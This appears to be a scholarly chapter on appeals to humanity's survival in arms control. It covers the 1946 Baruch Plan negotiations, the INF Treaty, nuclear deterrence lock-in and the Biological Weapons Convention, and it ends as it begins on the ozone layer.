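Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, met Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 and urged them to tell the Soviet government about the atomic project before anyone had a weapon. He thought that secrecy between allies would start an arms race as soon as the war ended. That September the two leaders rejected the idea and agreed to have Bohr watched in case he leaked information to the Russians. Soviet intelligence did approach him in 1945, and the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, sent Stalin a report on the meeting, which is covered in the Cold War International History Project's *CWIHP Bulletin 4* (1994).

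Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, reached a similar conclusion for more practical reasons. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they wrote in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, and that after that only an international agreement against secret research and surprise attack could give security.

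In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, warned against using the bomb on Japan without notice. They proposed demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of many countries, because a surprise attack would destroy the trust that international control needed. They added that the United States would be at a disadvantage in an arms race, since so much of its population and industry was in a few large cities.

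That last argument is about the nation, and so is most of what Bush and Conant wrote. The scientists feared for all of humanity, but they were writing to American officials and appealed to American interests. At this stage the two narratives supported the same policy.

### The American plan

In March 1946 the State Department published a plan by a committee under Dean Acheson and a board of technical advisers under David Lilienthal. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that built the bomb, shaped most of it. The Acheson-Lilienthal report rejected a ban policed by inspectors, finding "no prospect for security against atomic warfare" in such a system (quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan for Atomic Weapons*). A country could use the same mines and many of the same plants to make either electricity or bombs, so inspectors would have had to guess at its intentions.

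The board wanted an international authority to own all plants used for dangerous activities, so anyone else who ran one would be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose. According to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*, the report relied on shared development of nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and did not propose outlawing nuclear weapons.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch told the delegates, "We must elect World Peace or World Destruction." He said they represented the peoples of the world as well as their governments, and he dismissed talk of "narrow sovereignty" as a new name for isolationism.

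The speech is close to a textbook case of humanity securitization. The referent object was the world, and the danger was a weapon against which there was no adequate defence. The extraordinary measure was an authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, manage every plant capable of making bomb material, and hold the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. It would also spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, presumably to stop any one country from seizing them all.

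Baruch added two demands to the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme, that violators face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and that no great power be able to veto it. He justified the speed with an estimate that a country seizing one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

A week later, the London weekly The Spectator (1946) conceded that there had been room for one more great speech on the subject, but then called for "a truce to great speeches" and a factual study of what control would involve.

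### Who would disarm first

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention banning the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons. States would destroy their stocks within three months of the convention taking effect and only then consider how to make sure everyone complied, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history by the US Department of Energy.

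Baruch had proposed the reverse order. The Authority would first survey and take charge of raw materials and plants, in stages set by treaty. The United States would wait until the controls worked and governments had agreed on penalties before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over its technical knowledge.

Each order would have left one side exposed for a time. Under Baruch's plan, foreign officials would have mapped Soviet uranium and entered Soviet plants while the United States still had its bombs. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs while nobody could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Sincere concern for humanity on both sides would not have removed this risk.

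The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed less about inspection than their opening positions suggest. By the autumn of 1946, Soviet officials had accepted the principle of permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov had agreed that the great powers should have no veto over the inspectors' daily work. But the Soviet Union wanted inspectors to supervise a ban on nuclear weapons and did not want an international body to own its nuclear industry.

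The veto over punishment was harder to settle. Gromyko argued that the UN Charter required the five great powers to agree before the Security Council acted, and that Baruch's scheme would undermine the Council. The Soviet Union also had a practical reason to keep the veto, since it could count on only one friendly vote among the other eleven members of the commission. Without the veto, a majority that it expected to vote against it could have authorized punishment.

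The veto was arguably a poor issue for Baruch to insist on. Punishing a great power would have been dangerous however the vote went, and other states could still have gone to war over a serious breach if the punishment was vetoed. The commission's report acknowledged that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence under the UN Charter.

### The vote

On 30 December 1946 the commission voted ten to none to adopt a report containing the American principles, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), reporting for the *New York Herald Tribune*, treated the vote as a triumph for Baruch and called the veto the only major point of divergence. This was too hopeful, because the order of steps was also still in dispute. Gromyko had renewed his demand for an early convention banning nuclear weapons that same morning, whereas the report put the ban inside a comprehensive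 control treaty.

The absence of a negative vote also meant little. The cable *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs* records that the Australians had suggested the two opponents could abstain and list the passages they disliked. The Americans then pressed for a vote.

The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. According to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress (Wu, 1972), the negotiators issued a second report and then a third, in May 1948, in which they admitted a stalemate. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that November by 40 votes to 6. The plan had moral support but no mandate, because the Soviet Union, the one government whose agreement mattered, was among the six. The talks ended in November 1949, shortly after the first Soviet nuclear test.

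### How sincere was the appeal to humanity?

In Washington it was sincere up to a point. The offer to give up a monopoly was real, and few states have proposed anything like it. But Baruch also said in his speech that a country about to give up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it", and he made the offer subject to American constitutional processes, which meant Senate approval. Truman, who was only half persuaded that the bomb was an existential threat, wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm against it. On 1 July, while the commission was meeting, the US Navy and Army began a series of atomic tests at Bikini. The United States also had a military reason to keep the bomb. Wu notes that it had demobilized quickly and tried to use the weapon as a substitute for large numbers of troops.

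Soviet private papers are more revealing. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway examined cables between Stalin and Molotov from late 1946. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, had complained in October that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for lacking verification, and he asked to add a point on inspection, which Stalin approved within two days.

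This sequence looks more like an attempt to repair a negotiating position than a change in how either man saw the danger. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Holloway concludes that Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either.

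Soviet speakers also used universal language. When the United States proposed suspending the commission's work in 1948, Dmitry Manuilsky of the Ukrainian Soviet Republic accused the Americans of wrecking disarmament and told the UN Security Council that this was "a fundamental question touching all States, countries and peoples". Both sides named humanity as the referent object, but each cast the other as the obstacle, so the link between them stayed negative.

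Britain hedged on international control. It joined the first call for such control in November 1945 and voted for the American plan on 30 December 1946, but nine days later a small, secret committee of ministers decided to build a British bomb.

This fits Sears's account reasonably well, since neither great power let the humanity narrative override the national one. But other explanations predict the same result. Rabitz, a political scientist who studies the international regulation of technology, argues that when a technology is new, uncertainty and unequal capabilities create a severe collective action problem. On that view, the talks would probably have failed whatever anyone said about humanity. The case shows that a solemn appeal from the leading power is not enough to produce agreement. It can't show much more, because there was never a time when both governments believed the appeal.

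### Nuclear winter and the Geneva statement

By the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union each had more than enough warheads to destroy the other. In December 1983 five American scientists, including Carl Sagan, published a study in *Science* on how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate. In many of their scenarios, soot blocked most sunlight and temperatures in continental interiors fell to between −15 and −25°C. They found large effects even from a 100-megaton attack on cities, which would use a small part of the world's arsenals. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, working in Moscow, found severe cooling with a different model.

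By 1986, some American modellers had concluded that the cooling from a nuclear war would be milder and shorter than first predicted. Research since 2007 has revived the concern, and Lewis-Jones cites findings that even a regional nuclear war could kill as many people as the Second World War and significantly alter the climate.

Nuclear winter mattered for the argument about humanity because even a first strike that destroyed every enemy missile would have brought cold and hunger to the country that launched it. This also makes it poor evidence about the referent object, since a state that cared only about its own citizens would have had the same new reason for restraint. The finding did not force a change of policy either. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that the possibility of nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence.

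Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, said many years later that the Soviet and American models had been a great stimulus to act. This is direct testimony from the person who made the decisions, but leaders who look back on a success tend to explain their decisions by noble motives.

Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan met in Geneva in November 1985. In their joint statement, they declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised not to seek military superiority. Reagan had used the sentence before Gorbachev took office, including in his January 1984 State of the Union address. The sentence doesn't mention humanity, and a general concerned only with his own country could agree with it. The two leaders had not said it together before, and doing so showed each government, and its generals, what the other was prepared to say in public.

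Reagan's private views combined both narratives. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. He concluded that the country must do everything it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

### Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. He and Reagan came close to agreeing on a similar plan in Reykjavik that October, when they discussed eliminating the weapons within ten years. The meeting collapsed over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to develop missile defences, some of them based in space. Gorbachev wanted to confine the programme to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, although he offered to share the technology. He presented the system as protection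 for everyone, but Soviet planners saw it as a shield behind which the United States could strike first. Both men seem to have wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, but they couldn't agree on what each would be allowed to do if the other broke the agreement.

In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that any deal on intermediate-range missiles also limit missile defence. He and Reagan signed the INF Treaty on 8 December. It banned ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the June 1991 deadline the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors counted missiles at bases, watched their destruction, made short-notice visits, and kept a permanent post outside one missile plant in each country.

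| | The 1946 proposals | The INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who had nuclear weapons | Only the United States, of the two | Both, in very large numbers |
| What states would give up | All nuclear weapons and, in the American plan, national control of dangerous plants | One class of missiles |
| Order of steps | Each side wanted the other to take the first risk | Both destroyed missiles over the same three years |
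| Inspection | By an international body | By each side on the other's territory, for thirteen years |
| Response to cheating | Punishment without a veto, in the American plan | Withdrawal on six months' notice |

The 1987 treaty avoided almost everything that had blocked agreement in 1946. Both sides had missiles to destroy, so neither had to disarm first. Neither had to trust a UN majority, and if one side cheated, the other would still have had thousands of long-range warheads to protect itself. The preamble described nuclear war as devastating "for all mankind", but the withdrawal clause let either state leave if its own supreme interests were in danger. The negotiators may have succeeded in good part because they attempted much less than those in 1946.

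### New ideas or a failing economy?

The usual material explanation starts with Soviet decline. Growth had slowed since the mid-1970s, and estimates commonly put military spending at 15% or more of national output, compared with about 6% in the United States. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that this burden pushed Soviet leaders towards retreat and made new ideas about security attractive. Gorbachev's private remarks shortly before Reykjavik support this argument. He told colleagues that without an agreement the country would face an arms race beyond its strength and would lose it.

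Soviet economic decline does not easily explain the timing of the treaty. The economy was already in difficulty in November 1983, when Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on the same missiles. The treaty also saved little money directly, since the Soviet Union had already built the missiles and had to pay to destroy them. If economic pressure were the only cause, we would expect the Soviet Union to have cut its large conventional army first, since it cost far more.

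The explanation based on ideas focuses on what changed in 1985. Soviet doctrine had treated international politics as a struggle between classes. Gorbachev put interests common to all people above those of any class, and argued that neither side could be secure if the other felt insecure. In securitization theory's terms, this changed both the referent object and the source of the danger. If the threat was nuclear war itself, the United States no longer had to be the enemy. The change in the source of danger may have mattered more, because it allowed Gorbachev to see inspection as reassurance, where earlier Soviet leaders had seen espionage.

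Scientists helped the ideas gain influence. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has traced how contacts between Soviet and Western researchers influenced Soviet arms policy. In the summer of 1986, American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site under an agreement between a private environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. This was an early and fairly harmless trial of foreign monitoring on Soviet soil. In February 1987, the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov told a Moscow forum on the survival of humanity that the Soviet Union should stop tying missile cuts to limits on missile defence. Gorbachev did so two weeks later. Other advisers had urged this too, so Sakharov's speech may have mattered less than its timing suggests.

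This treaty also has an ordinary military explanation. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes, while the Soviet missiles covered by the treaty threatened Europe and Asia but not the American mainland. The Soviet agreement to give up more than twice as many missiles as the United States was therefore less generous than it looks. A cautious Soviet general could have defended the exchange without any concern for humanity as a whole, although many generals disliked it.

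The explanations are compatible. Soviet decline made some agreement desirable, and removing the Pershing missiles made this one worth having. But it is hard to explain why the Soviet government accepted such intrusive inspection, or talked seriously about abolition, unless Gorbachev's beliefs had changed. Of Sears's three variables, leaders' beliefs changed most visibly between 1983 and 1987. The evidence supports the view that the humanity narrative contributed to the agreement once a leader with other reasons to settle had adopted it.

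### How the weapons became permanent

The INF Treaty left nuclear deterrence intact, and many people had apparently come to depend on it. A month after the Reykjavik summit, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, flew to the United States to secure Reagan's public commitment to deterrence, because Britain's defence relied on weapons that he had offered to abolish.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* traces this dependence to the disagreement of 1946. By the time most leaders accepted that the bomb threatened humanity, alliances and military plans already relied on it. Rare disasters also get less attention than they deserve, a pattern known as the "tragedy of the uncommons", and much of the expected harm from deterrence would fall on people not yet born.

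An example with invented numbers shows how this can trap one generation after another. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there is a 2% chance each year of a major conventional war, and that with them there is a 0.5% chance each year of a nuclear war and no other major war. Over thirty years, the chance of war is about 45% without nuclear weapons and 14% with them. If a conventional war does 100 units of harm to people alive at the time and a nuclear war does 300, the expected harm is 45 units without nuclear weapons and 42 with them, so a generation that considers only itself has a slight reason to keep them.

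If a nuclear war would do another 300 units of harm to people born later, the expected harm with nuclear weapons rises to 84, which makes them a bad choice for humanity. If no war has occurred, the next generation faces the same figures and makes the same choice. Over five hundred years, the chance of a nuclear war is about 92%. Better information would not change any generation's choice, because none of them is mistaken about the odds. Whether nuclear weapons are a good choice here depends on the referent object, provided that "humanity" includes people who do not exist yet.

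Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, argued that perpetuating deterrence is foolish if it fails to prevent war, and that if it succeeds for now, it exploits later generations by giving present ones "a better chance of dying in bed". Short of abolition, he proposed that Britain and France consider disarming and that Russia and the United States cut their arsenals deeply, since a small deterrent ought to be as stable as a large one.

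It is less clear when the weapons became locked in. *The Birth of Nuclear Eternity* disputes the belief that people have always thought nuclear weapons were here to stay, and argues that political possibilities narrowed sharply in the 1960s. If so, a different outcome may have remained possible for two decades after the failure of 1946. Reykjavik suggests that even later, two leaders were more open to giving up the weapons than the institutions around them were.

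The 2026 article extends the argument to climate engineering and, more tentatively, to AI. Reflecting sunlight with particles might hold down warming for decades, but temperatures could then rise suddenly if a war or pandemic interrupted the work. The parallel with AI depends on whether developers could end the risk by making advanced systems safe once and for all, or would have to keep them safe indefinitely. If the danger lasted, each further step could look acceptable even though the risks added up.

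### Did deterrence keep the peace?

Defenders of deterrence, however, argue that the failure of the Baruch Plan did no great harm and may even have been fortunate. The United States and the Soviet Union fought no direct war in more than four decades of hostility, despite crises over Berlin and Cuba that might well have led to war in an earlier age. On this view, a world that had abolished the bomb could have fought a third world war with conventional weapons and then raced to rebuild the bomb. Defenders of deterrence also argue that peace did not require concern for humanity, because each government needed only to fear for its own country.

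The historian Campbell Craig, whom Lewis-Jones cites, accepts part of this. He credits nuclear fear, not the supposed stability of a world with two great powers, with preventing war between the superpowers. But he doubts that fear will work forever, and concludes that only a world state with a monopoly of major weapons could end the danger. The political scientist Daniel Deudney shares the worry but thinks states are far more likely to accept deep, verified arms cuts than to create a world state.

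The long peace is also weaker evidence than it seems. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since Nagasaki. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 3.6% in each of those years, there would still have been about a one-in-twenty chance of avoiding one throughout. The record therefore counts only against an annual risk well above 3.6%. Lewis-Jones describes a set of war games about a conflict over Taiwan in which three of fifteen rounds ended in a large nuclear exchange. The players knew it was a game, so the proportion is weak evidence of what real leaders would do, but the games do show that people who understand deterrence can still fail to stop an escalation.

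Lewis-Jones goes further and argues that survival cannot motivate deterrence, because deterrence puts survival at risk. He turns instead to *ontological security*, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. Nuclear powers have built their identities around their weapons and their enemies, he argues, so disarmament feels like losing part of who they are, even when it would make them safer. One of his examples is NATO's promise to remain a nuclear alliance for as long as nuclear weapons exist.

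The first step of that argument is not well supported. A government can risk its survival because it believes the alternative is riskier, and defenders of deterrence say they are doing this. The NATO promise can also be explained strategically, since an alliance might not want to disarm while its rivals keep their weapons. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which a state kept its arsenal after its own officials had concluded that the arsenal made it less safe.

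Despite this objection, Lewis-Jones's practical advice still holds. He writes that protecting humanity will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security. In a related draft, he worries that many disarmament campaigners only try to make the weapons seem less valuable, without building support for protecting humanity. The INF Treaty referred to all mankind and, for a while, also served each side's interests. *Framing the Bomb* dates the recent collapse of nuclear arms control from the end of that treaty in 2019. By then the United States was accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, and China, which had never been a party, had built many missiles of the kind the other two had given up.

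## The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. In its preamble, governments declare themselves determined "for the sake of all mankind" to prevent the use of disease as a weapon. A similar appeal had failed for atomic energy in 1946. American officials who discussed biological weapons in secret in 1969 wrote mostly about matters other than the good of humanity, so the convention may be weaker evidence than its preamble suggests that concern for humanity can bring rivals to agree.

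### From a British paper to a treaty

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. States could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The United States had signed the Protocol but never ratified it.

A ban on possessing biological weapons seemed out of reach. A diplomat at the UK Mission to the United Nations (1967) told the writer of one treaty proposal that germ weapons ought to be easier to ban than others. But he feared that the Soviet Union would never accept the necessary inspection, and that the United States would never accept a treaty without it.

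Britain pushed for a ban anyway. In July 1968 the disarmament minister, Fred Mulley, told Parliament that chemical and biological weapons should be a priority when the disarmament committee in Geneva met again, according to Hansard (1968), the official record. On 6 August he gave the committee a working paper on "microbiological warfare", listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. The paper separated biological weapons from chemical ones, which several armies valued more. In July 1969 Britain proposed a full draft treaty, which a minister's statement in Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* describes as a ban on use, production and possession.

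Neither superpower welcomed the idea at first. American diplomats wanted to study verification before anyone drafted a treaty, and the Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together. The American position changed in November 1969, when President Richard Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons. The Soviet government agreed to a separate biological weapons treaty in March 1971. That August, the United States and a group of seven communist states, including the Soviet Union, submitted identical texts. The Office of the Historian has published one of them as *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971).

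The superpowers had dropped some of Britain's proposals. In November 1971 the British MP Greville Janner asked the government to restore two of them, according to Hansard (1971). One was an explicit ban on use, which would have overridden the reservations to the Geneva Protocol. The other was an automatic investigation by the UN Secretary-General whenever a state complained of a biological attack. Under the final text, a state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Britain's 1968 paper also included a provision on helping the victims of a violation. According to The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018), negotiators rewrote it several times and deleted it entirely once before restoring it near the end of the talks.

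The powers had disagreed over inspections and the veto in 1946. They agreed quickly in 1971 because the treaty required no inspections and left the veto in place.

### What American officials wrote in secret

In April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected criticism of the programmes to grow. The Vietnam War, in which American forces were using tear gas and herbicides, had already made the subject sensitive. In *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, Wampler (2001) writes that the administration felt an urgent need to respond to the public.

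That October the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, set out the choices in a top-secret paper, now published by the Office of the Historian as *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*. They wrote that a small quantity of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but that commanders could not predict the effects or be sure of confining them, even within a large target area. Disease also works slowly, so by the time the United States had recognized an attack and infected the enemy in return, retaliation would probably achieve nothing. In an all-out nuclear war, biological weapons would be redundant. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

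Officials considered four policies: keeping a full arsenal, keeping only agents that disable people, doing research for both attack and defence, and doing research for defence alone. The staff wrote that the political damage from a full arsenal would be "unacceptable", with no military advantage to offset it. Laird's office recommended defensive research only, and every agency agreed except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

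Nixon apparently reasoned in the same way. In a 1995 newspaper column, *Iraqi Germs Cannot Be Ignored*, his speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would never use the germs, so they could not deter anyone, and that it would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. This is one man's memory of a conversation about 25 years earlier, but it closely matches the staff's paper. If it is accurate, Nixon could give up biological weapons partly because he relied on nuclear weapons, which also endangered everyone.

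Officials also knew that biological weapons were cheap and that virtually any industrial country could make them. The staff didn't develop this into an argument about weaker states, but others did. According to *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson told senators in April 1969 that American conduct could have an important and possibly decisive effect on whether such warfare spread. He also sent studies to his former Harvard colleague Henry Kissinger, now Nixon's national security adviser. The United States had a national interest in preventing that spread, because a country with thousands of nuclear warheads gains little from a cheap way to kill large numbers of people, while a poor country might gain a great deal. American scientists who proved that germ weapons worked would have been helping their country's future enemies.

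Officials treated public revulsion mainly as a political problem. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, urged Kissinger to give any renunciation extensive publicity to overcome the "skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" that earlier policy had caused. The ambassador to the United Nations warned that his delegation would have considerable difficulty without a settled position, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the declassified papers. After the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved it, which Nixon thought would give "our house liberals something to think about".

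In public, Nixon emphasized the danger to everyone. In his remarks of 25 November 1969, he warned that biological warfare could have uncontrollable consequences and might cause global epidemics. He ended by saying that mankind already had too many means of destroying itself. He also called chemical weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", a phrase the negotiators later applied to biological weapons in the convention's preamble. When he sent the treaty to the Senate in August 1972, he mentioned both the nation and humanity. Byron (2012), in *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy*, quotes him as expecting the treaty to improve the security of "the United States and the world community" and to keep biology in "the service of mankind".

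### Which came first?

On one reading, concern for humanity made the treaty possible. Britain had proposed a general ban before the United States reviewed its weapons, and revulsion against germ warfare was one reason for the review. Without that revulsion, keeping an arsenal would have been much less politically damaging, and the Joint Chiefs might have kept their programme because nobody objected.

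The other reading is that the United States first decided it did not need the weapons and then supported a treaty in humanity's name. The order of decisions in 1969 favours this reading. The National Security Council staff noted that only the fourth policy, research for defence alone, would allow the United States to support the British draft, and they treated that support as a separate, later choice. Minutes released by the Nixon Library (2019) show that when senior officials discussed the paper on 30 October, they asked for a specific section on the draft. A month later, Kissinger recorded the renunciation in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* and associated the country with the British proposal. But the treaty was still part of the plan. The State Department's Office of the Historian says the announcement was meant to prepare the way for the convention and for ratification of the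 Geneva Protocol.

Comparing the weapons is more informative than the order of events, because the same government made different choices about each of them.

| Weapon | Military value, as officials saw it in 1969 | Danger to people far from the war | American policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Doubtful at best | Possible global epidemics | Give up the weapons and destroy the stocks |
| Lethal chemical | A possible reply to a chemical attack in Europe | Mostly local | Give up first use but keep stocks |
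| Nuclear | Central to deterrence | Potentially global | Keep |

Nixon's speech condemned chemical weapons just as strongly on moral grounds, yet the United States kept a stock of roughly 30,000 tons of chemical agent at the time of the review and kept the option of retaliating with it. This comparison alone is inconclusive, since chemical weapons are also less likely to endanger people on other continents. But nuclear weapons do endanger them, and the government kept those too. Danger to humanity was therefore not enough to make the government give up a weapon it thought useful.

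For biological weapons, the two readings are hard to separate. The main military objection was that nobody could control where a disease went, and this was also what made the weapons a danger to mankind. An official could accurately describe an uncontrollable epidemic as a poor weapon in a secret paper and as a threat to the world in a speech.

Nixon's willingness to act alone is better evidence that the United States was calculating its own interest. In the illustrative game of two racing states, a useless weapon has a prize of zero. A state that counts only its own losses then expects −20 if it races alone and 0 if both hold back. If its rival races, it expects −30 from joining in and −20 from holding back. Restraint is better in either case, so the state can hold back without trusting its rival or caring about the rival's people. This closely resembles the American decision, since Nixon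 gave up the weapons before the Soviet Union had promised anything.

The case therefore supports the argument that national reasoning can be a step towards a shared regime. Each government can decide for itself that it is better off without a weapon, and a treaty can then record those decisions and extend them to other governments. Some writers now make a similar argument about AI. The case is weaker evidence that *national securitization* can be such a step, because officials did not present biological weapons as an emergency that threatened the nation's survival. An alarmed government might well have built more of them. The council's staff called the threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable", and compared costs and benefits much as they might have done for an unneeded aircraft. In securitization theory's terms, this was close to normal politics, apart from the secrecy.

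Nixon himself thought little of the achievement. In 1970, while widening the war into Cambodia, he complained to Kissinger that people had praised them for all the wrong things, including "germs."

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972 and became one of the three governments that keep its official texts, along with Britain and the United States. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that did secret work on biological weapons. The Soviet weapons programme existed before the signing but grew enormously afterwards. At its height, tens of thousands of people worked in it, and it developed weapons from anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

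In April 1979 a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident, but the convention gave them no right to enter the site, and American scientists disagreed for years about whether the official explanation was plausible. Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party's chief in the region at the time. In 1992, as president of Russia, he acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak and that the weapons programme had continued in violation of the convention. By then defectors had described the programme to Britain and the United States. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point out that the convention's own procedures had failed to detect the programme.

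Soviet suspicion of the United States may explain part of this. Wampler gives several reasons for it. In 1964 a retired head of the American programme had suggested stopping a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by spreading brucellosis, a bacterial disease, over the Soviet Union. Nixon's order also allowed work on offensive techniques where defensive research required it. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had violated the order by keeping a small stock of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. This revelation could have strengthened the Soviet programme, but it came too late to explain why the expansion began.

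Soviet officials also seem to have judged the weapons differently. By later accounts, leading Soviet biologists persuaded the government in the early 1970s that new genetic techniques could make germs far more effective as weapons. If so, the two superpowers signed the same text with opposite beliefs about the value of what they were giving up, and the preamble's language about all mankind did not reveal that difference.

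### Agreement and compliance

This history helps to resolve an apparent contradiction in Sears's work. In his dissertation abstract, he lists the convention among three case studies of "macrosecuritization (failure)", while summaries of his ten episodes count biological weapons as at least a partial success. The brackets around "failure" are easiest to read as allowing for both failure and success, since the dissertation is about why attempts fail but includes at least one that did not wholly fail. If so, Sears did not change his mind about the case.

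Coding agreement and compliance separately is still useful. The ban on biological weapons is a success on agreement, because the great powers reached one. On compliance, the record is split. The United States largely complied and dismantled its arsenal, apart from the CIA's stock, while the Soviet Union violated the ban and built a larger arsenal. A single label such as "partial success" hides this difference.

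The treaty itself may have had little effect on the superpowers. Nixon had ordered the American stocks destroyed before there was a treaty, and the Soviet government continued its weapons program despite it. The treaty may have done more to discourage other countries. Today no government openly claims a right to possess biological weapons, although it is hard to say how many would have wanted them without the treaty.

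The Soviet violation is a problem for Sears's theory because it means the ban never had a great-power *consensus* behind it in any useful sense. The Soviet government expanded its arsenal soon after signing. The INF Treaty, which included inspections, is a more convincing example of cooperation.

### Attempts to add verification

Wasil and colleagues conclude from the convention and other agreements that strong verification is essential. The Soviet case shows what can happen without it, but not that negotiators in 1971 could have obtained a better treaty. The Soviet Union would probably have refused inspections, as the British diplomat had predicted four years earlier, so the negotiators may have had to choose between an unverified ban and no ban.

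Inspection would also have been difficult. A laboratory can use the same pathogens and much of the same equipment to develop a vaccine or a weapon, and the convention allows work for peaceful and protective purposes. Inspectors would often have had to judge intentions, as they would have at nuclear plants in 1946.

In the 1990s governments began to negotiate a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant facilities and accept visits. The George W. Bush administration rejected it in July 2001. According to Wampler, American officials doubted that the measures could reliably verify compliance and worried about exposing defensive research and confidential business information. The first objection was that the protocol would not protect anyone very well, while the others concerned what the United States and its companies might lose. Critics of the decision argued that imperfect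 inspections would still have made cheating harder.

The talks then stalled until 2022, when a review conference created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group's subjects include compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the group had provisionally agreed 93.5% of its draft report by the end of its August 2026 session. The group has five working days left, in December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that a failure could send the process back to "square one". Some delegates have begun to wonder about using the Geneva Protocol instead, perhaps to investigate alleged attacks.

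The draft would also commit governments to less than one might expect from the percentage. As of August, its verification section was mostly about which questions governments should discuss next. Even if they agree on every word in December, they will still have to negotiate whether anyone may inspect a laboratory.

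## The ozone layer and climate change

In the 1980s scientists warned that industrial gases were changing the atmosphere in two ways that endangered people everywhere. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were destroying the ozone layer, which screens out harmful ultraviolet light. Carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas was warming the planet. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve their use of CFCs and later ended it almost completely. They have also signed several climate agreements, but the UN estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100.

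The ozone case matters to Sears's argument because it is the only one of his successes that withstands the objections to his coding. If national interest also explains it, his ten episodes include no clear case in which presenting a threat as one to humanity led rivals to cooperate.

### From a warning to a treaty

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and break down ozone. The gases last for decades or longer, so one country's factories would affect people in every country for generations. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFC production. That May, British scientists reported in *Nature* that a large hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring.

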